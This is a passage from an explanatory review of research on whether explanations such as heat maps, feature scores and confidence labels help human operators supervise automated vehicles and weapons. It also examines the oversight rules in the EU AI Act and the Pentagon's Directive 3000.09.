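For a braking car, the three levels might be "stopping before the crossing", "because of a cyclist on the right", and "at a standstill in three seconds, two metres before the line". An attribution can supply only part of the second level. It doesn't tell the operator where the car will stop, which may be the most urgent thing to know. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome, not the reasoning.

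The model also gives a standard for success. When a machine gives advice, four outcomes are possible:

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Proper disuse |

A good display should lead to more proper use and more proper disuse. Chen and colleagues stress that transparency should not always raise trust, since a person who learns more about an unreliable machine ought to trust it less. They also list a fifth outcome, in which the operator correctly rejects bad advice but then makes another bad decision. Experiments with only two options cannot detect this, because anyone who rejects the wrong option picks the right one, whereas an operator who rejects a car's planned path still has to find a better one.

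### Choosing between two unmanned vehicles

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use explanations better when they can ask for them. On each mission, participants chose the better of two unmanned vehicles, such as a drone and a boat, to send to a search area. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Each factor had an importance weight, and conditions such as rain along the route could change the factors' values. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right on 80 percent of missions.

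The basic display showed how important each property was. The full display also had bar charts showing the value the Recommender had calculated for each vehicle and property, the conditions it had taken into account, and how much each condition had raised or lowered that value. For each property, a green frame marked the vehicle that the Recommender rated better. In terms of the design choices above, the full display used bars and contrasted two alternatives.

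In the first of two experiments, 73 students each completed 150 missions and could choose the display themselves in 50 of them. Across both experiments, people asked for the full display on 41 percent of the missions where they had a choice. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than with either fixed display.

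The full display didn't improve accuracy even when it was always on, but people decided faster with it. The sample in the first experiment was large enough to detect an effect of the size found in earlier studies 95 percent of the time, so the null result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, when Tatasciore and colleagues combined the data from all their experiments with this task, they found that the full display improved accuracy, reduced workload and increased trust.

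*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an earlier experiment of the same kind, provides the most complete numbers. In it, 131 students each completed 100 missions with the basic display and 100 with the full one. They had at most 25 seconds per mission, and the Recommender was right on 75 percent of them.

| Measure | Basic display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
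| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 58 | 61 |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Acceptance of good advice rose by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual convention. Workload fell by 0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect.

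Weighting the two accuracy rows by how often the advice was right gives 82.5 percent correct decisions with the basic display and 86.5 percent with the full one. Accepting every recommendation would have given 75 percent. But the same students chose correctly on about 83 percent of their 20 practice missions, when they had no advice. If those missions were equally difficult, the Recommender with its basic display saved about two and a half seconds per decision but did not improve the decisions. The students did better than they had without advice only when they used the full display, and some of that gain could come from practice.

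It's unclear why the full display improved accuracy in 2024 and not in 2025. In the 2024 experiment, students used one display for 100 missions in a row, while in 2025 the two fixed displays alternated at random. Perhaps people need to use the same display for many missions in a row to learn how to read it, but neither experiment tested this.

### Why wrong advice gets through

The full display gave the students the information they needed to catch the Recommender's mistakes. If the Recommender had failed to account for rain on the route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the bar chart. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the chart showed the wrong number. The students still accepted 27 percent of the wrong recommendations.

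The students couldn't simply reject every recommendation with a visible error. In 10 percent of the missions where the advice was correct, the Recommender had made an error too small to change the answer. So a student had to find the error and judge whether it mattered.

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell good advice from bad from how ready they are to agree. If H is the share of correct advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

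d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. From the average rates in the table, d′ rises from 1.66 with the basic display to 1.95 with the full one, while c falls from −0.25 to −0.36.

The bars therefore helped the students tell right advice from wrong, but the students also became more inclined to agree with the advice. If only the first change had happened, they would have rejected about 77 percent of the wrong advice instead of 73. The stronger tendency to agree cancelled most of the gain in wrong advice rejected.

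Tatasciore and colleagues connect this with automation bias, in which people use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. The design may contribute to this bias, because the green frame marks the Recommender's conclusion even when that conclusion is wrong, which draws attention to the reasons for agreeing. Marking the conditions that the Recommender had overlooked would be more useful, but a program that could identify them could have included them in its calculation.

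Other experiments have produced better and worse results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites one from 2021 in which more transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling good advice from bad. It also cites one from 2023 in which participants knew in advance how reliable the program was. The full display helped them reject wrong advice when the program was unreliable but not when it was reliable, perhaps because they saw little reason to check a reliable program.

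Earlier army research also found that the benefit depends on the circumstances. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that access to a program's reasoning reduced complacency in one experiment but had little effect in another. Adding ambiguous information made complacency worse. The apartment-price experiments described earlier fit this pattern, since seeing a model's weights made people less likely to correct an obvious error.

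The engineer Rajabiyazdi statistically reviewed ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect. The displays also differed so much between studies that an average may not be very informative.

### What caused the improvement?

Even where the full display helped, attribution may not be the reason. The display combined the second and third levels of Chen's model, because its bars showed both what the Recommender had considered and how each vehicle would perform. *Deciphering automation transparency* notes that earlier experiments paired extra information with a recommendation. People might do as well or better with the information alone, because they would have to make up their own minds.

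The bar charts also did arithmetic for the students. With the basic display, students had to find the conditions on the map and add or subtract their effects in their heads. This probably explains why workload fell slightly with the bar charts. Chen and colleagues had expected more information to increase workload, but had also suggested that a display could offset the extra reading by doing calculations for the operator. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, an earlier study of people managing several robots, also found better performance without increases in workload or response time, though it noted that previous research had found increases in both.

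A heat map gives the operator a second picture to interpret and does no arithmetic for them, so there is little reason to expect it to save work in the same way.

The bars were also certain to be faithful, because the Recommender compared a few numbers according to a fixed rule and the display could show every step. For a neural network with millions of inputs, the bars would come from one of several attribution methods that may give conflicting results. These experiments therefore show roughly the best that this type of explanation can achieve, and the bars still did not help students catch more errors.

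### Less time and more uncertainty

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds for the same kind of choice. With 12 seconds, they were less accurate and reported a higher workload. The full display improved accuracy, but it didn't reduce the harm from time pressure.

Even in 12 seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 167 metres. The experiments therefore provide useful evidence about an operator who assigns drones to missions or answers requests from stopped vehicles, but little about a driver who has to decide whether to brake.

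Showing uncertainty might reduce over-reliance. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent. The labels were accurate. In each block of missions, 45 of 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of 50 "somewhat confident" ones were correct.

| Label | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
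|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 12.0 s |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 10.3 s |

The students used the labels sensibly, responding more slowly and sceptically when the Recommender was less confident. But they didn't get better at telling good advice from bad among either the more confident or the less confident recommendations, and the group with labels did no better overall than the group without. The label also made the rare confident mistakes harder to catch, since students accepted 36 percent of them.

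*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2006 experiment with a similar trade-off. Pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft, and those who saw the program's confidence at each moment were less likely to follow wrong advice. But many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes correct.

Showing uncertainty also seems to have a limited effect on trust. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust rose as the display showed more of the program's reasoning, but adding information about uncertainty didn't raise it further. By Chen's standard this isn't a failure, because whether that information should raise or lower trust depends on how reliable the program is, and a display that always raised trust would be worrying.

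### How much detail can a heat map have?

A more detailed explanation is more accurate but takes more effort to read. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe this trade-off mathematically. Their explanations are heat maps that group similar inputs and give each group one colour. Let X be the original inputs, Y the value that the machine assigns to them, and Z the group that each input belongs to. The program looks for the grouping that maximises

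I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z),

where I is mutual information in bits, as in the tests for leakage. The first term measures how much the groups reveal about the machine's values, and the second measures how complex the grouping is. A larger β makes complexity more costly, so the program produces fewer groups.

Suppose four equally common regions of a scene have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Showing all four separately takes 2 bits and loses nothing. Showing two groups takes 1 bit, but how much is lost depends heavily on which regions are grouped together.

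| Grouping | Complexity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 2 bits | 0 |
| {0.9, 0.8} and {0.2, 0.1} | 1 bit | 0.0025 |
| {0.9, 0.1} and {0.8, 0.2} | 1 bit | 0.125 |

The last two maps look equally simple, but a viewer who assumes that each pixel has its group's average influence makes 50 times as much squared error with the last map as with the one before it. An ordinary heat map with a grid of large squares can have this problem, because it groups pixels by position instead of influence.

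Sanneman and colleagues tested whether complexity and error predict what people experience. They recruited 51 online workers and analysed the answers of 45. Participants had to understand what a simulated robot valued on a 5 × 5 grid. In one version the values fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. Each participant saw a heat map with one to eight regions, ranked features by importance, drew the path they thought would collect the most value, and rated the workload.

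| Correlation | Random values | Steadily changing values |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the map with correct ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Error of the map with quality of the path | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity of the map with workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

The task itself partly produces the strong correlations in the first two rows, because someone who reads an inaccurate map correctly will give inaccurate answers. These results mainly show that people could read the maps. The workload result is more informative because the design did not guarantee it. It suggests that maps with more regions are more tiring to read, at least when the values have no simple pattern.

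A second experiment, with 47 other participants, used colours instead of grid positions as the inputs. Maps with less error still led to better rankings, but no longer to significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues say this may be because the display was more complicated. People may understand which features matter and still be unable to predict what the machine will do.

None of the participants was under time pressure, and they took about 20 minutes on average to complete the grid experiment. The heat maps also described known values and involved no neural network or photograph. The trade-off probably applies to operators too, but the best number of regions for a camera image in a moving car is still unknown.

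### A harpoon and a pickup truck

Military designers have proposed displays of influence for decisions where a mistake could kill someone. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes the screen an officer would see in each of several invented scenarios.

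In the first scenario, a submarine scans its surroundings through a periscope camera. A program recognises two civilian vessels but cannot classify a third as civilian or military. It draws a red box around the third ship, warns the officer, and offers an explanation in the form of two heat maps, one for each possible label. The maps show that the front of the ship counted in favour of "military", so the officer zooms in on it, recognises a whaling harpoon, and concludes that the ship is a fishing boat. The submarine dives to avoid a collision.

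The designers also ran this analysis on a real picture of a whaling ship. The program's top two classes were training ship, at 28 percent confidence, and patrol boat, at 20 percent. The random-masking method RISE traced the military class to the harpoon and the civilian class to the rigging.

This is a good use of a heat map, because it directs the officer to a part of the image that they can check. But the map doesn't identify the harpoon, since a gun in the same place on a real patrol boat could produce much the same colours. The officer identifies it by zooming in and using their knowledge of ships, and an officer who zoomed in on the whole ship might have found it without a map. To measure what the map adds, an experiment would have to compare officers who have both tools with officers who have only the zoom.

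The second scenario concerns a military camp. An airborne sensor detects a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people to the east. Ranked bars show that the number of objects, their speed and their direction contributed most to the threat assessment. The program identifies the group as people with high confidence, but cannot determine whether they are playing, running or digging. The officer turns two cameras towards them. The people are children playing, and the vehicle is a truck with armed passengers, which has just turned onto the road to the camp.

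The bars are easy to read and show why the program raised an alarm, but not whether the alarm was justified. A delivery driver in a hurry would produce the same bars, so the officer uses the cameras to check the alarm.

In both scenarios, the software requires the officer to click on warnings and records the clicks. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB argue that this lets people check later whether the officer made an informed decision. A click proves only that a warning was on the screen and someone dismissed it. Many students accepted wrong advice with the contradicting evidence in front of them, so such a record could make an officer look better informed than they were.

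### Scores that nobody can act on

An operator may understand a feature score but have no use for it. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of research on factories that adapt to their workers, concludes that feature scores from methods such as SHAP and LIME make sense to data scientists but that factory operators can rarely act on them.

Pereira and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts fatigue from sensors on workers' bodies, which its developers tested on 43 people in a real factory. SHAP identified the rotation speed of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors. A dashboard showed the physiological readings and a continuous fatigue score. Knowing that chest rotation matters doesn't help a worker or a shift manager much. Pereira and colleagues would prefer an instruction such as "lower the bench 85 cm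 to reduce overhead reaching".

An instruction to change the bench would certainly be more useful, but it is no longer an explanation of the model. It implies that changing the bench would make the worker less tired, while the attribution shows only that the model's prediction depends on chest rotation. Someone has to establish separately that the bench causes the rotation and that the rotation causes the fatigue. If either link is missing, following the instruction won't reduce the fatigue.

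The conclusion about factory operators is a judgement from a survey with one detailed example, not an experimental result. Pereira and colleagues call for studies with real operators to test explanations for different roles. The conclusion seems plausible for vehicles too. A supervising driver can't work out what to do from "cyclist, 0.20", but would at least know where to look from "slowing, cyclist may pull out". An operator also needs the authority to act. Pereira and colleagues point out that telling people about a machine's uncertainty is useless if they can't override the machine.

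### From students to trained operators

The student experiments are the strongest evidence about how people respond to advice in general, because they had random orders, hundreds of decisions per person and objectively correct answers. In several samples, people accepted more good advice without rejecting more bad advice, and there is no obvious reason why this should apply only to students. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to operators of real vehicles, who have far more training but may never learn whether an intervention was necessary. The students had about 20 minutes of instruction followed by practice, and the program showed them after every mission whether they had been right.

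Online workers are a reasonable sample for testing whether people can read a display at all. If many of them cannot interpret a map with eight regions when given unlimited time, a driver with two seconds won't do better. Success among online workers is weaker evidence about drivers, because the workers have nothing else to watch.

Displays of influence are more likely to help engineers, who have time to compare methods and can test a suspicion by changing the input. But even experts don't always use these displays carefully. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed often chose between conflicting explanations by intuition.

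There is little evidence that displays of influence help trained operators. The pilots in the icing experiment benefited from seeing the program's confidence, but this was not a display of influence. The safety driver in the CW-Net tests corrected a wrong belief about a cyclist after seeing the concepts, but that was one driver with an experimental planner whose faults the researchers knew about. Kong and colleagues put pilots and operators of advanced military systems in a separate category because they need more detailed and specialised information than ordinary users. This is a sensible design principle, but it doesn't establish that these operators would use the information well.

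The largest difference between the experiments and real supervision may be how often the machine is wrong. The students saw a wrong recommendation on every fourth or fifth mission. If a vehicle instead made one bad decision in 1,000, an operator who behaved like the students with the full display would have a 73 percent chance of catching it, but would also override about 90 good ones. Real operators would soon learn to accept nearly everything, and the experiment with the reliable program suggests that they would then stop checking the explanations.

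## Does an operator need an explanation or evidence of reliability?

An operator who has stopped checking explanations is relying on the machine's past performance, even if no one has measured it. Some lawyers and campaigners still consider explanations essential, at least for weapons. Others would rather give operators training, information about the situation, or measured error rates.

Suppose a military base has an air defence system with cameras and radar. At dusk, in the rain, the system labels a small object "attack drone" and will launch an interceptor in eight seconds unless the operator cancels. The object could instead be an ultralight aircraft with a person in it.

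### The legal case for showing the deciding features

Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines how explanations would affect the lawful use of weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Explanations would let people see in simulated tests which cues a weapon relies on, she writes, though they wouldn't make it better at telling civilians from combatants. Commanders could then decide which tasks to give the weapon. If it later attacked civilians, an inquiry could trace responsibility to whoever made that decision.

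Most of these benefits come before the eight seconds begin. Salmanowitz expects that explanations would help the operator at the screen notice early mistakes in targeting. If the display highlighted a raindrop on the lens, the operator should probably cancel. If it highlighted a pair of wings, the operator would learn little, because drones and ultralights both have wings.

She also suggests that a weapon could be designed to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria. A person would then not need to read the explanation in time, but a program would be relying on an explanation that might not be faithful.

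In December 2020, the campaign group Article 36 argued for a stricter approach in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*. It proposed a legal requirement that people be able to understand how a weapon works inside. This would prohibit some systems altogether and give weapon reviewers and courts something to examine in the rest.

It is hard to decide what counts as understanding. Under a strict standard, any network with millions of inputs would fail, and a heat map would hardly help because attribution methods can disagree about the same decision. Any network with a heat map would meet a lenient standard.

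Accountability also doesn't depend on the operator seeing an explanation at the time, because investigators can calculate it weeks later if the system has stored its sensor data and the exact version of its software. A law requiring these records would help a court more than one requiring a heat map on the operator's screen.

### Handlers instead of users

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly benefit the engineers who design a weapon or look for the cause of a fault. During a mission, an unsupervised weapon has no operator to read them. When an operator is supervising, a short explanation leaves out the subtle factors behind the decision, while a full one takes too long to read and may require training in computer science. Wood also worries that explainability could become a "check box" that makes a weapon seem safe to use, and that commanders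 would then put less effort into training people on each system.

Wood compares a good operator to the handler of a military dog, who can't read the dog's mind but knows from long training together when it is reliable and when it is likely to misbehave. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but doubts that a written description would help a stranger, who wouldn't know what "faster and more frantic" should be compared with. In the air defence example, an experienced operator might know that this system often gives false alarms in the rain, and cancel within a second.

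This fits the time limit well, because recognising a familiar situation is fast. But the analogy has weaknesses. A dog's behaviour is fairly stable from day to day, whereas a software update can change a network's behaviour overnight. Handlers also find out regularly whether the dog was right, while an air defence operator may see very few real attacks. Familiarity with ordinary days could therefore make operators confident in the system without teaching them how it behaves in an attack. Wood's argument is also philosophical, and he presents no experiment that compares experienced operators with and without explanations.

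Wood's main historical example is the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He cites an assessment that blamed overconfidence in the ship's combat system and a poor interface. He concludes that the crew needed better teamwork and communication, not an explanation of the software. This is convincing for the overconfidence, but the poor interface was a fault in how the ship presented information to its crew, so the case also supports better displays.

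### When a display adds to the problem

A better display doesn't have to contain more information. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) warns that visualising an AI system's reasoning adds complexity that can weaken human control. In intense combat, reading the explanation becomes one more task. Explanations can also persuade operators who ought to check further. Puscas reports that most existing visual tools make sense mainly to machine-learning experts. For real-time decisions, she considers it more useful to show what the system is doing than to explain an output afterwards.

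Even a single number can be hard to use. Puscas discusses proposals to show the operator something like an 87 percent probability that an object is a legitimate target. The operator still has to decide whether 87 percent is enough and what the other 13 percent represents. They might also react differently if the same estimate were shown as "13 percent uncertain".

Tests could show what a score of 87 means. If about 87 of every 100 objects with that score had turned out to be attack drones in similar conditions, the operator would know how often to expect a mistake. Without such tests, the score is only a network output on a scale from 0 to 100. Even a tested score wouldn't settle the legal question, because the law treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt and doesn't define doubt as a percentage.

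Puscas adds that a fully explained system could shift all the blame for errors onto the operator. If the display had highlighted the wings and the operator hadn't cancelled, an inquiry might conclude that the operator knew the reason for the launch and accepted it. Yet the operator may not have had time in eight seconds to notice that the wings belonged to an ultralight.

### Rules that people can read directly

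The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes that, at least for important decisions, people use models simple enough to read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Wood describes one of her examples, in which two heat maps explain a network's response to a photograph of a dog. One map shows the evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other shows the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look very similar, so a person who saw only one couldn't tell whether the network's answer was sensible.

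Some weapons already follow readable rules. Close-in weapon systems, which defend against missiles, identify threats mainly by speed and heading, according to Wood. Radar can measure both, so a rule such as "faster than 200 metres per second and heading within five degrees of the ship" would be readable at every step from the sensor reading to the decision to fire. An operator could check it at a glance and foresee its mistakes, such as treating a friendly jet returning on a direct course as a threat.

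A camera doesn't output the label "attack drone", so the rule would need a network to identify the object first, and that network would still be opaque. If the network misidentifies 5 percent of objects, every misidentification leads to a wrong decision, and the rule makes the wrong decision for 1 percent of the correctly identified objects, the total error rate is 5 + 0.95 = 5.95 percent. About five-sixths of these errors come from the network, and nobody can find those by reading the rule.

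Splitting the system this way still lets an operator who reads "drone, 40 metres per second, heading for the base" compare each item with other information, such as a flight plan or a radio call. Concept bottleneck models extend this idea to more properties, although their scores may contain hidden information.

Replacing the network with a directly readable model is much less promising for raw sensor data. Puscas notes that readable models, such as linear ones, are usually far less powerful than opaque ones, and a weighted sum of every pixel is too long to read. The apartment-price experiments showed that even a short formula doesn't guarantee good supervision.

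### Context instead of scores

Operators could also get more information about the situation rather than about the model. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tests this with a simulated Mars landing. It argues that methods such as LIME and SHAP are too unstable for important real-time decisions, and that SHAP is also too slow.

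Participants decided whether a probe should follow a proposed path to the surface. All saw six charts about the path, which showed information such as the probe's speed and heating. Some also received context beforehand, namely the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the required angle of entry. Everyone made a decision, saw the computer's recommendation, and could then change their mind. The experiment had two phases with 90 online participants each. The computer was always right in the first phase. In the second, without the participants knowing, it was right 60 percent of the time and failed in particular weather.

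Context helped most when the computer was wrong. As participants received more context and engaged with it more actively, the share of wrong recommendations they accepted fell towards 40 percent, a statistically significant effect. Across all decisions in the second phase, the effect on how often participants agreed with the computer was not significant. Participants with context also reported more effort and mental demand.

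Following four in ten wrong recommendations is still a lot. The comparison also favoured context, because the computer's failures depended on the weather, which the control group couldn't see. No group received feature scores, so the experiment doesn't show that context works better than those scores do. Nobody told the participants about the computer's limits, although that would have been the most direct help.

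The participants had no time limit, and nobody could go through three screens of context and six charts in eight seconds. But context has an advantage over a heat map in urgent decisions, because much of it changes slowly, while the heat map is new each time. The air defence operator can know that it is raining, and that rain causes false alarms, long before an alarm sounds.

### Error rates without explanations, explanations without error rates

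Someone has to measure the effect of rain to know how much it matters. One version of the air defence system, System A, comes with error rates for each condition but no explanations. Another version, System B, highlights the influential part of the image at every alarm, but nobody has measured its errors. The figures for System A are invented and assume 200 harmless aircraft for every attack drone.

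| System A | Clear daylight | Rain at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless aircraft that cause an alarm | 0.1% | 4% |
| Attack drones that cause an alarm | 99% | 90% |
| Alarms that are real attacks | 83% | 10% |

The last row follows from the other two. In rain, 200 harmless aircraft cause an average of 8 alarms and one attack drone causes an average of 0.9, so only about one in ten alarms is real. An operator who knew only that the system detects 90 percent of attack drones would trust its alarms far too much.

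Whether to let the system launch also depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If W is the harm from shooting down a harmless aircraft and M the harm from letting an attack through, launching is the better choice when the probability of a real attack is above

W / (W + M).

If W is four times M, this threshold is 80 percent. The operator of System A should then let it launch in clear daylight and cancel in rain, unless other information about the object changes the odds. Better still, the commander can switch off automatic launches whenever it rains, so the operator doesn't have to decide within eight seconds. The base then needs another defence for rainy evenings. Puscas lists limits on where and when a weapon operates as one of three practical measures of human control, along with limits on the weapon itself and supervision during use.

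System B gives the commander no basis for such a rule. It might help the operator with a single alarm, for example if the highlighted area is a cloud. But a highlight on the object itself isn't very reassuring, since the average maps for false lidar detections looked much like those for correct ones.

| Decision | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Allow automatic launches in rain? | Supported | Not supported |
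| Cancel this particular alarm? | Supported only by the average for the conditions | Supported only if the highlight is clearly in the wrong place |
| What should engineers fix? | Shows which conditions cause errors | Suggests what the network responded to |
| Who is responsible for a wrong launch? | Shows whether the commander accepted a known risk | Shows what the operator could see |

The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. Suppose tests of a combined system show that the highlight lies outside the object in 30 percent of false alarms and 5 percent of real ones. The probability that an alarm is a real attack then becomes:

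| Position of the highlight | Clear daylight | Rain at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 87% | 13% |
| Outside the object | 45% | 2% |

In clear daylight, the highlight now changes the decision, because 45 percent is below the threshold of 80 percent. In rain, the operator should cancel whatever the highlight shows, and so doesn't need to look at it. This calculation is possible only because someone measured the 30 and 5 percent figures. An operator therefore needs evidence that an explanation is reliable before acting on it.

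### Why measured error rates are not enough either

Showing that a system's error rate is low takes many tests. If the system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To show that fewer than one harmless aircraft in 1,000 causes an alarm, testers need about 3,000 harmless flights with no false alarms. Repeating this for each combination of four kinds of weather, three distances and two light levels would take 72,000 flights, because there are 24 combinations. Ten conditions, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations and require about three million flights, so the curse of dimensionality affects testing too. In practice, testers have to choose a few conditions they expect to matter, and an enemy can look for one they left out.

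Measured accuracy can also mislead if the tests resemble the training data too closely. The networks that identified military vehicles in radar images did well in tests while relying heavily on the surrounding ground, so their error rates might not have held on different ground. Shapley values revealed this reliance without any further test recordings.

That is a good reason to require explanations before deployment, and it supports Salmanowitz and Article 36 on weapon reviews. It doesn't require the operator to see the explanations. The operator benefits because engineers have used them to check whether the error rates are likely to hold outside the test.

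### What European law requires

*Article 13* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires "high-risk" systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the systems. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy, how it was measured, and the "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

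The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's "capacities and limitations", interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of something to take into account.

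Neither article requires a feature-level explanation, though the wording is general enough that a regulator could decide users of a particular system can't interpret its output without one. The duty to report accuracy does not depend on such a decision. If the Act applied to the two air defence systems, System B would clearly violate it, while System A would already meet one of its main requirements.

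These rules don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

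Many autonomous machines will remain outside these two articles even then. The Act as adopted in 2024 excludes purely military systems and leaves road vehicles and aircraft largely to their own product laws. Since the 2026 amendments, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains, though the Commission can add AI requirements under the machinery rules.

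### What the Pentagon requires

The main requirement of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Wood points out that the directive also includes explainability as a factor in developing and using such weapons. But it doesn't prescribe feature scores or heat maps for the operator, so an engineer's account of how the system works could also count as an explanation.

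The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no version newer than the January 2023 text appears to have become public by early December. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee also endorsed a draft law that would require appropriate human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

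A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Less testing could itself impair judgment, because the air defence operator might never learn that nine out of ten alarms in the rain are false, and would then have little to base a decision on in eight seconds.
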